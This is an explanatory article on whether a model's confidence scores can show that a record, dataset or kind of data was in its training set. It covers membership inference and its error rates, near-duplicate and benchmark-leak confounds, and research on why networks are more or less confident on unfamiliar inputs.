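# Model Confidence as Evidence of Training Data

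## What confidence is and what it is supposed to prove

Model confidence is the probability that a trained machine-learning model gives to an output. An image classifier that labels a photograph "robin" also gives that label a probability, such as 0.84. A language model gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Confidence tends to be higher on material that resembles the training data, because training adjusts the model to give high probability to the right answers on that data.

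Many people would like to infer a model's training data from its confidence. Developers of large models rarely disclose what they trained on, but an outsider can often query the model and look at the probabilities. If a model predicts a novel unusually well throughout, the novel may have been in the training set, but it may also be easy to predict, or the training set may have included long quotations from it or other books by the same author.

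### From raw scores to confidence

Take a small classifier that sorts photographs into three birds: robin, wren and magpie. Its developer trained it on 10,000 labelled photographs that volunteers took in British gardens in spring. For a new photograph the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 4 for robin, 2 for wren and 1 for magpie. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

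p(robin) = e^4 / (e^4 + e^2 + e^1) = 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.84

Wren gets 0.11 and magpie 0.04. The largest of the three, 0.84, is the maximum class probability, and this is usually what people mean by a classifier's confidence. (Some use the word for the whole list: Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, call all the class probabilities "confidence values".)

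Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. If the bird is a robin, the loss is 0.17; if it is a magpie, the loss is 3.17. The confidence is 0.84 in both cases, so high confidence means low loss only when the network is right. Computing the loss requires the true label, so someone who doesn't know it has only the confidence to work with.

A language model does the same with a much longer list of classes. The classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. A passage's score is the average loss over its tokens, and its perplexity is the exponential of that average. An average loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of picking among seven equally likely tokens at every step. Low perplexity means that the model predicted the text well.

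In the bird example, the 10,000 photographs are the training set. The training distribution is the population they came from, which is all the pictures that such volunteers might have taken in such gardens in spring. Suppose a volunteer took two pictures of the same robin and uploaded only one. Both are in-distribution, but the uploaded picture is a member of the training set and the other is a non-member. A picture of a robin in snow, taken at night by a motion-triggered camera, is out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is any systematic difference between two sets of inputs, such as season or image quality for photographs and date, source or style for text.

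The maximum class probability has long been used to detect such shifts. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed treating an input as in-distribution when this probability is above a set threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and still rates the score as a hard baseline to beat. But the score sorts inputs by distribution, and nothing in the method separates the robin photo the volunteer uploaded from the one left on the camera.

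Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own, because it may be poorly calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated classifier labels photographs with 80% confidence, about 80% of those labels are right. If the bird classifier labels 1,000 photographs at around 0.84 and gets 650 of them right, then 0.84 overstates its accuracy. Networks with a softmax output commonly err in this way; *Igeood* (2022), a later paper on out-of-distribution detection, describes their raw probabilities as usually "spiky". An investigator therefore learns very little from 0.84 alone and needs to compare it with the network's confidence on other inputs. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing those inputs.

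### Three different claims

People use high confidence to support at least three claims about training data, and they need different evidence.

A record claim is about one item, such as that this exact photograph was among the 10,000. Testing such a claim from a model's behaviour is called membership inference. A dataset claim is about a collection, such as that the developer used this volunteer group's archive. The usual method for testing it, dataset inference, pools evidence from many records. A population claim is only about the kind of data, such as that the developer trained on spring photographs of garden birds. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls tests of this sort property inference or distribution inference, and gives the example of estimating what fraction of a training set has some sensitive attribute.

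A population claim can be true while the record claim is false. Suppose a regional newspaper publishes a report on a flood. A news agency syndicates it, and forty other sites run it with a new headline and a paragraph or two missing. Later stories quote the mayor's statement from it word for word. The newspaper has also published thousands of other local reports in the same house style. Now a developer's web crawler misses the original page and collects everything else. The resulting model will predict the original report very well. The developer did train on local news, on this paper's journalism, and on most of the sentences in this very report. The record itself was never in the training set. (Whether the dataset claim holds depends on how one draws the dataset. The other articles may have come from the paper's own site or from an aggregator.)

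The distinction matters outside the laboratory because it can decide a legal complaint. A syndicated copy may be as bad as the original if the complaint is that somebody copied the words, but which copy the developer used decides the case if the complaint is that the developer got around a paywall or ignored a request not to crawl.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how far syndicated copies can mislead a test. They took 200 articles with natural near-copies from CC-News, a collection of web news, and 100 articles without any. They then fine-tuned 128 versions of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and randomly chose which versions would get each exact article. They set the test to flag 1% of articles when neither the article nor a near-copy was in the training data. When only near-copies were present, the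 test flagged 99.7%. For articles that had no near-copies, the rate stayed close to the intended one. Most of the error came from shared wording. When the near-copies were paraphrases that had almost no phrases in common with the original, the test flagged 10% of absent articles at a setting meant to flag 5%.

The newspaper's other articles, which only resemble the flood report, have a weaker effect, but it can still exceed the effect of membership. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model with public training data. They added about 7,800 documents, with most of the added tokens coming from scientific papers on arXiv, and compared the result with the developer's own run, which used the same data otherwise. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.042 nats per token on average. (A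 nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms; this gain makes each token about 4% more probable.) Papers inserted once gained a further 0.023, so resemblance to the new data moved the scores nearly twice as much as membership did. For papers inserted eight times, membership had the larger effect, at about 0.16.

### Who makes such claims

Copyright owners are the most visible group. *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders' Infringement Claims* (Morgante, 2025) describes how they have to prove that a developer used their works while the developer keeps the training data secret. Morgante gives the example of a US federal judge who in August 2025 dismissed a group of authors' claim of direct infringement. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites Getty Images' suit against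 Stability AI and the New York Times' suit against OpenAI as cases where such proof plays a part.

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI's models on technical books from O'Reilly Media, the second author's company. They showed a model a real paragraph among three machine-written paraphrases, in all 24 possible orders, and counted how often it picked the real one. GPT-4o picked the real paragraph more often for paywalled text from books published before its training cutoff than for text from later books. The smaller GPT-4o Mini, with the same cutoff, showed almost no difference. Rosenblat and colleagues treat this recognition as evidence of training, but say that it does not establish training on its own.

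Privacy auditors care mostly about record claims. Shokri and colleagues give the standard example. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, then learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that the person has the disease. A population claim is no substitute for a record claim. If the model has learned a real correlation between a visible trait and the disease, anyone can apply it to people whose records the hospital never held, and no choice of training records would prevent that. Membership also matters legally in Europe, because data-protection principles do not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, lists membership inference among the attacks a regulator may expect a developer to have tested before claiming that a model is anonymous. It adds that passing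 such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

People also use confidence to check whether benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models, have leaked into the training data. If the questions and answers did leak, a high score may reflect recall rather than ability. Unusually low loss on the test questions is one of the older warning signs, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cautions that "low loss need not imply memorization", and its own test does not use confidence. The researchers let four models keep writing after they had answered a question, and counted a leak only when a model wrote out another test question and its reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in this way, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Giving no credit for leaked questions cut ERNIE's average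 over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models.

### How much a flag is worth

Most tests of whether a record was in the training set compute a score and flag the record as a member if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is how many times as probable a flag is if the record was in the training set than if it was not. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, and a flag with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence of membership, however confident the model was.

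Suppose a test flags 80% of members and 40% of non-members, a ratio of 2. It is run on 1,000 articles, and other information suggests that about 100 of them were in the training set, so each starts with a 10% chance of being a member. The test flags 80 of the 100 members and 360 of the 900 non-members. Of those 440 flags, 80 are right, or about 18%. A flag doubles the odds of membership from 1:9 to 2:9, so a flagged article is still more than four times as likely to be a non-member as a member.

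The test's flags are unreliable here mainly because its false positive rate is too high. At a rate of 1%, the same test would flag 80 members and 9 non-members, so 90% of its flags would be correct. Even a test that caught only 20% of members would be correct in 69% of its flags with a 1% false positive rate.

Real tests can be much weaker than that. Banaei and colleagues' main test compared the model with an almost identical one trained without the inserted documents, an advantage no outsider has. For documents inserted once, it caught 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If 0.2% of the documents under suspicion are members, a flag from this test is correct 0.8% of the time. If 5% are members, it is correct 17% of the time, and if 50% are, 79% of the time. This starting percentage, or prior, can matter more than the test, and the two sides in a lawsuit are unlikely to agree on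 it.

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can therefore hide how a test performs at the strict thresholds an accusation requires. For example, the test that caught 3.8% of members had a respectable-looking AUC of 0.767.

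The meaning of an AUC also depends on which two groups it compares. Rosenblat and colleagues report an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o on paywalled text, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.60 to 0.96) because they had only 24 books. They compared books from before the training cutoff with books from after it, so the AUC measures how well the scores separate older books from newer ones. Reading it as separation of members from non-members requires assuming that nothing but training made the older books easier to pick out.

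The false positive rate needs the same care, because an article can be absent from the training data while near-copies of it are present. In the experiment of Liu and colleagues, a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 62 when the training data contained no near-copies. When it did contain them, the ratio fell to 1, so a flag carried no information about the exact article. The scores were still excellent evidence that some version of the story was in the training data, with an AUC of 0.98. An auditor who wants a single false positive rate for the exact article has to average over both situations. If one absent article in ten has near-copies in the training data, the rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%, rather than the 1% the auditor believed. Outsiders rarely know how many absent articles have near-copies, and Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that outsiders cannot establish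 the false positive rate of such a test on a commercial model at all.

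## Why networks are usually more confident on familiar inputs

Training raises a network's confidence through both memorisation and familiarity. Memorisation lowers the loss on the specific records the developer used, while familiarity makes the network's learned features respond strongly to any input of the kind it trained on. Both raise confidence on the robin photograph that the volunteer uploaded, but only familiarity raises it on a robin that somebody photographed in another garden and never uploaded. The volunteer's second picture of the same robin falls somewhere in between, because it shares details that the network may have memorised. Only memorisation is evidence that a particular record was in the training data, but an outsider who looks at a confidence score sees the two effects combined.

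### Memorisation and familiarity

Both effects come from the same training step. Suppose the network gives the uploaded photograph probabilities of 0.84 for robin, 0.11 for wren and 0.04 for magpie. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one, which is 1 for robin and 0 for the others. The step therefore pushes the robin logit up in proportion to 0.16 and the other two down in proportion to 0.11 and 0.04. It does this by changing weights that the network uses for every photograph. Part of the change strengthens the response to a red breast, which raises the robin logit for every picture that shows one. Another part strengthens the response to details found only in this photograph, such as a smear on the lens, and doesn't help with any other picture.

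Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, turned the distinction into a measurement. A text to which a model gives probability p takes about −log2 p bits to encode with the model's help. They compare this cost with the cost under a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of such text, and their estimate comes to

memorised bits = max(0, log2 p_model(text) − log2 p_reference(text))

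If the reference needs 1,000 bits to encode an article and the model under study needs 900, the model has memorised 100 bits of it. If both need 900, the model has memorised none of it, however low its loss. One example is a training text that contains 2^100 as a problem, followed by the 31-digit answer. A model that has learned to multiply can give those digits high probability without having stored them. The measurement depends on the quality of the reference. For real text, the reference was a larger model trained on a much bigger collection that included the smaller model's training data, so the estimate excludes whatever the reference had itself memorised.

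To find out how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised more as the amount of text grew, until they reached roughly this capacity. Adding more text beyond that point made them memorise less and generalise more. One model the researchers mention has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise an average of one bit per 520 tokens.

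Training doesn't raise confidence evenly across texts, because some are repeated more often than others. In Banaei and colleagues' OLMo experiment, a text's resemblance to the new data affected confidence more than inserting the text once did, but not more than inserting it eight times. For an ordinary document that appears once in a large training set, a confidence score probably mostly reflects the document's resemblance to the rest of the training data.

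Familiarity also varies a good deal among inputs that nobody trained on. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, took six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gave them new images. They used a separate network to measure how close each new image lay to the training images, and kept only the predictions for images with near neighbours. This raised accuracy. For one classifier that got 70% of the new images right, the filter achieved about 45% of the greatest possible improvement, averaged over stricter and looser settings. (They use "confidence" for this closeness and did not study the softmax probability, so the result concerns accuracy.)

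### The result that needed explaining

Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* reports early measurements of the confidence gap. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and compared its maximum class probability on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on pictures of scenes. The AUC was 0.95. A classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, separated digits from printed characters with an AUC of 0.85.

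The same digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Its confidence still separated digits from noise with an AUC of 0.90, because it was usually even higher on real digits.

Confidence was less useful for telling two sources of text apart when the sources were similar. For a part-of-speech tagging network trained on the Wall Street Journal, confidence separated Journal text from tweets with an AUC of 0.80. For weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style, the AUC was 0.61 and the network's average confidence was 93%.

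Hendrycks and Gimpel used held-out test examples as the familiar inputs in these comparisons. None of the inputs, familiar or unfamiliar, were in the training data, so memorisation cannot explain the gap in confidence.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* credits the baseline with showing that a model of labels given inputs can detect a shift without modeling the inputs. Published AUCs ranged from about 0.75 to 0.99, whereas an AUC of 0.5 would be expected if softmax confidence could not register unfamiliarity. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) collects statements from several papers and talks that it cannot. It was not obvious why the method worked, because a classifier's loss rewards only the right label on training data, not low confidence elsewhere.

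### Lengths and angles in the final layer

Pearce and colleagues start from the last step of the network. By then the network has turned the input into a list of numbers, the final-layer activations, which one can treat as a vector z. Each class has its own weight vector w, and the logit for a class is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The softmax then becomes

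p(class i) = exp(‖w_i‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_i) / Σ_j exp(‖w_j‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_j)

Here ‖z‖, the norm (length) of the activation vector, measures how strongly the features respond. The angle θ_i measures how well their pattern fits class i.

If a photograph of a robin produces logits of 4, 1 and 0, with robin highest, robin gets a probability of 0.94. If the activation vector keeps its direction but loses half its length, the logits halve to 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of robin falls to 0.74. At a quarter of the original length, it falls to 0.54. Robin remains the most probable class throughout. Pearce and colleagues prove that a shorter activation vector lowers confidence however the weight vectors are arranged.

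The effect of the angle depends on how the weight vectors are arranged. In the ideal arrangement, all weight vectors have the same length, the biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) are zero, and the cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors is −1/(K−1), where K is the number of classes. The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Under some simplifying assumptions, including equally common classes and at least K−1 activations in the final layer, this arrangement provably gives the lowest loss, because the loss falls as each class forms a tighter cluster farther from the others. Trained image networks came fairly close to the ideal, although with many classes the vectors for related ones, such as breeds of dog, pointed in somewhat similar directions.

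With evenly spread weight vectors, an unusual pattern of activations lowers confidence even when the activation vector is no shorter than usual. For example, the three bird classes might have weight vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, with an activation vector of length 3. If the activation vector points along the robin vector, robin gets 0.98. If it turns halfway towards the wren vector, robin and wren get 0.50 each. It can also turn away from all three weight vectors at once by tilting out of their plane. The final layer of a real network may have hundreds of dimensions, so there are many directions in which it can tilt. Tilting it 60 degrees from the robin vector, straight out of the plane, halves every logit, as halving its length would, and robin drops to 0.83.

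This guarantee fails when the weight vectors are arranged unevenly. Pearce and colleagues construct a case with weight vectors pointing up, left and right. An activation vector pointing right gets a confidence of 0.665. Turning it about 26 degrees downwards raises the confidence to 0.700, even though it no longer lines up with its class's weight vector.

To test whether the arrangement of the final weight vectors matters, researchers trained versions of LeNet, a small image network, on three of the MNIST digits, with the vectors either fixed in various positions or left free to train. They then showed the networks pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. Every version labelled about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained vectors were good at separating digits from clothes by confidence. So two networks can have the same training data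 and accuracy and still differ greatly in how well their confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

Even spacing makes the network less confident on clothing only if the clothing also produces short or oddly directed activation vectors. Pearce and colleagues attribute such vectors to filtering. Each filter in an image network responds most strongly when a patch of its input matches the filter's pattern. Training tunes the patterns in each layer to whatever distinguishes the classes. A shirt contains few of the strokes that distinguish a 3 from a 7, so the filters respond weakly, and the strokes it does contain rarely occur in the combinations found in digits. In larger networks trained on five image datasets, unfamiliar inputs tended to produce shorter activation vectors and worse-fitting angles. Deeper networks separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better, even after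 extra depth had stopped improving their accuracy.

They also ran a more literal test of the filter. They shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, which allows 2^81 possible images, trained a network on them, and then gave it 2^27 random patterns (about 134 million). The patterns that got the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but contained recognisable traces of that digit. The evidence is a judgement by eye on five patterns per digit. The test still illustrates familiarity without membership in the training set, since the chance that any of these patterns was a training image is negligible.

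### Overlap and extrapolation

Researchers who distrust softmax confidence usually blame extrapolation, in which an input lands far beyond the training clusters in the final layer and receives even higher confidence than the training data. Pearce and colleagues compared extrapolation with overlap, in which a familiar and an unfamiliar input produce the same final-layer activations. Overlap is harder to fix because no score computed from those activations can distinguish the two inputs.

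They trained a ResNet-18 network on each of five datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They computed the AUC first from the softmax output, then from a statistical model fitted to the final activations of the training data. The statistical model avoids the extrapolation problem because it gives a low density to anything far from the training clusters. They attributed the improvement in AUC to removing this problem and the remaining shortfall from 1 to overlap.

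| Training data | AUC from softmax | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.963 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.887 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.909 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.806 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

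(The paper prints 0.7% rather than 10.7% for overlap on CIFAR-10, but its other figures require the larger number.)

Pearce and colleagues stress their finding that overlap does more damage than extrapolation on average, but extrapolation was the main problem for the two simplest of the five datasets. The estimate for extrapolation also includes the effect of ambiguous training images. The estimate for overlap is the remainder, so it includes any error from flaws in the statistical model.

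Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured overlap more directly. They trained a linear classifier to separate a network's final activations on familiar images from those on unfamiliar ones. The classifier had examples of both kinds, which a real detector would not have, so they could treat its remaining error as overlap that no method can remove. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two largely overlapped. A detector based on distances between features got an AUC of 0.537.

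Pearce and colleagues had hoped that pre-training on large datasets would remove this overlap. Their pre-trained networks showed almost none, but they tested those networks on different, easier datasets, such as satellite images against pictures of pets. Li and colleagues used a harder comparison, between ImageNet and photographs of similar things from classes not in ImageNet. Even a very large vision model with internet-scale pre-training lost more than 0.05 of AUC to overlap, and overlap shrank only slowly as models grew.

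Li and colleagues also object to the whole approach because a classifier's uncertainty is about which label to choose, and an image can be hard to label without being unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label fits and confidence is low. When they compared only these photographs with images from outside ImageNet, confidence separated the two groups with an AUC of around 0.6. This doesn't refute the explanation given by Pearce and colleagues, who had limited their claims to datasets with little ambiguity and to unfamiliar inputs from unrelated datasets. But disputes about training data seldom involve datasets as different as pets and satellite images, and are more likely to involve similar ones, such as two collections of garden birds.

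Some of the missing information may be present in the network but not reach the output. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights suppress features that do little to distinguish the known classes but would help to recognise unknown ones. Their detector uses the features from before and after this suppression, and outperformed earlier methods on several architectures.

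### The drift towards a constant answer

If confidence falls as inputs become less familiar, there is still the matter of where it ends up. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that predictions drift towards what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input and always answer the same:

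f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

N is the number of training examples, y_i is the correct answer for example i, and L is the loss. For a classifier, the best constant answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. If the bird collection has 5,000 robins, 3,000 wrens and 2,000 magpies, these probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so confidence on a very unfamiliar photograph should be near 0.5. Low confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on a reasonably balanced training set. If 9,500 of the 10,000 photographs showed robins, the drift would lead to 95% confidence in "robin" for a picture of a teapot.

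Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets. Most were image collections, with shifts such as added noise or blur, sketches in place of photographs, and skin lesions from patients in another country. One consisted of Amazon reviews by different groups of users. The researchers trained two families of image network (ResNet and VGG) and a small language network, DistilBERT, using three losses.

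They measured the shift by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The score was the average probability the classifier gave that the new inputs were new, with 0.5 meaning it could not tell the two sets apart and 1 meaning it separated them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the best constant answer for all three losses. Some of the networks predicted a number with a margin of uncertainty, and this margin grew with the shift, whereas it would have shrunk if unfamiliar inputs just made all outputs smaller.

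A known weakness of the score is that it can be high for images the network handles well. A set of ordinary training-type images that all share one feature gets a high score because it is easy to tell from the training set as a whole. The evidence from text is also thin. To make the shift in the Amazon reviews larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already shown that networks tend to be less confident on their mistakes, so this selection would produce some of the drift even if the users had stayed the same.

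Their explanation resembles the filtering account. The weights in a trained layer respond mainly to a small set of directions, and the features of unfamiliar inputs lie more outside that set. Less of the signal therefore passes through each layer, and the features shrink in the later layers, leaving the biases, which are constants. Kang and colleagues calculated what a network would output if the features at a late layer were zero, and the result closely matched the best constant answer. They found the same shrinking in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the features to a standard size. They also proved, for a simplified type of deep network, that only a very narrow range of features at each layer can lead to a large output. The measurements support the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs usually fall outside this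 range.

The two papers make the same prediction when the classes are balanced, because the class shares are equal and a softmax without biases also gives every class equal probability as the activation vector approaches zero. If the classes are unbalanced, whether the predictions agree depends on the biases.

There are exceptions, but they fit the explanation, since an unfamiliar input can evidently produce a strong response if it contains what the features respond to. Kang and colleagues used an adversarial method to make small changes to the pixels of MNIST digits, computed to push the network towards a mistake. The altered digits gave larger features than the originals and predictions further from the constant answer. Blurring photographs of faces had the expected effect on a network that estimated age, but speckled noise moved its predictions away from the constant and towards higher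 ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

### Language models

For a language model, the best constant answer is the frequency of each token in the training text. But one part of the explanation for image networks doesn't carry over directly. Because language models normalise their final activations just before computing the logits, an input can't lower the confidence simply by producing a short activation vector.

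*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism with much the same effect. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, have large weights but hardly change any logit directly, because they write to directions that the output weights map to almost zero, like the directions out of the plane in the example with three birds. This makes the activation vector longer, and the normalisation then scales all of it down, including the part that determines the logits, so confidence falls while the top-ranked token usually stays the same. To check this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average values and measured the change in loss, first with the normalisation free to adjust and then with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect, but it made no significant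 difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The even spacing of weight vectors holds only loosely in language models. Tight clusters and evenly spread classes are together known as neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) reports that, across hundreds of language models, this pattern emerges as size and training increase, even though some tokens are much more common than others. But language models can't reach the ideal arrangement, which needs at least K−1 dimensions for K classes. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

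The best evidence for a constant fallback in large models comes from Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, who studied four model families with between 0.4 and 405 billion parameters. In each they found a single direction in the final activations that encodes the overall token frequencies. It is absent before training and appears early on. They then split each prediction into a part along this direction and a remainder that depends on the context:

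p(token | context) ∝ frequency(token)^λ × fit to context(token)

The exponent λ shows how heavily the model relies on raw frequency. If one token is 100 times as common as another, it starts with a hundredfold advantage at λ = 1, a tenfold advantage at λ = 0.5, and none at λ = 0.

Liu, Arora and colleagues followed the exponent λ through 200 passages of Wikipedia text. It was high at the start of a passage and fell quickly as context built up. It stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, and when they joined two passages in the middle, it jumped at the join and then fell again. Larger models generally settled at lower values, and in Llama-3.1-70B λ became slightly negative, meaning the model lowered the probability of common tokens. The direction also affects what the model writes. Scaling its contribution down to 65% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model removed 14% of the model's errors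 on school mathematics problems. The same intervention helped eight other models at their best settings, though the gain was statistically significant for only one of them.

These results support the idea that a model falls back on a constant prediction when it has little useful information. They do not establish that unfamiliar text triggers the fallback, because the experiments varied how informative the context was, not where the text came from. Both halves of the joined passages were ordinary Wikipedia prose, which is about as familiar as text gets for a language model, yet the model still relied much more on raw frequency at the join.

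## Why networks can be confident on unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs usually weaken a network's response, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. In one very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move far from the training data. Similarly, models that estimate the probability of a whole image often assign higher probabilities to simple images from another source than to the images in their own training set.

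### Scaling an input until the network is certain

The units of many image networks apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, which makes every logit an affine function of the input (a straight line, if the input is a single number). There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each one the logits are

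f(x) = Vx + a

where V has one row of weights per class and a holds the constants. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what follows from this. Take almost any input x and multiply all its values by a growing factor α. If V never has two identical rows, which they consider a very weak condition, the probability of one class tends to 1.

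Multiplying by α moves the input outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never re-enters it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must end up in one of them for good. There, the difference between the logits of classes k and j is

α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

where v_k is the row of V for class k. Unless two classes tie exactly, one class has the largest v · x, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. The softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability that approaches 1.

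Suppose a network has one input and two classes, with logits 0.5x and −0.5x, and all its training examples lie between −2 and 2. At x = 1, the network gives the first class a probability of 0.73. At x = 10, far outside the training data, it gives 0.99995. Temperature scaling, a calibration method, could divide both logits by 10, but the probability would still reach 0.99995 at x = 100.

Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not apply directly to images. But a network can still be confident on unfamiliar images within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the resulting images.

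A radial basis function network behaves differently because each unit responds to how close the input is to one training example, and the response fades with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the training data. Layer normalisation also stops the logits from growing without limit, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Language models normalise in this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but a bounded logit can still produce a confidence of 99.9%. *CCD* (2026) describes another exception in models that read labelled rows of a table along with the row to classify. Their confidence falls back towards the prior when that row is far from the labelled ones.

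Kang and colleagues found that networks drift towards a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs. This is compatible with the theorem because their unfamiliar inputs mostly shrank the features in the later layers, while scaling an input up eventually enlarges them.

### Confidence on real images and on noise

Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence on unscaled images. They made noise images from random or shuffled pixels, which they blurred to add some larger structure.

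| Images shown | Network trained on CIFAR-10 | Network trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test photographs | 0.949 | 0.751 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.570 |
| Photographs from the other CIFAR set | 0.764 | 0.560 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.592 |
| Blurred noise | 0.825 | 0.614 |

Each network was most confident on photographs from its own dataset. But the CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise than on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look far more like its training data. It was also more confident on house numbers than the CIFAR-100 network was on its own test photographs. When the researchers adjusted the noise to raise confidence, average confidence reached 1.000 in both networks, though the images still looked nothing like photographs.

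As a remedy, they added such worst-case noise to the training and penalised confidence on it. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell to 0.10 on ordinary noise, the minimum with ten classes, and to 0.26 on house numbers, but it stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100 photographs. The theorem still applied, and the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose only from 8.1 to 45.3.

Rashid and colleagues later removed the unlimited growth by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit depends on the squares of the final activations, with positive weights, and squares eventually outgrow any linear function. If the one-dimensional network above gets a third logit of 0.1x² − 2, the first class has a probability of 0.69 at x = 1 but only 0.05 at x = 10, where the extra class has 0.95. In tests on noise scaled up 10,000 times, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, ordinary networks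 accepted more than 99% of the noise and networks with the extra class accepted none.

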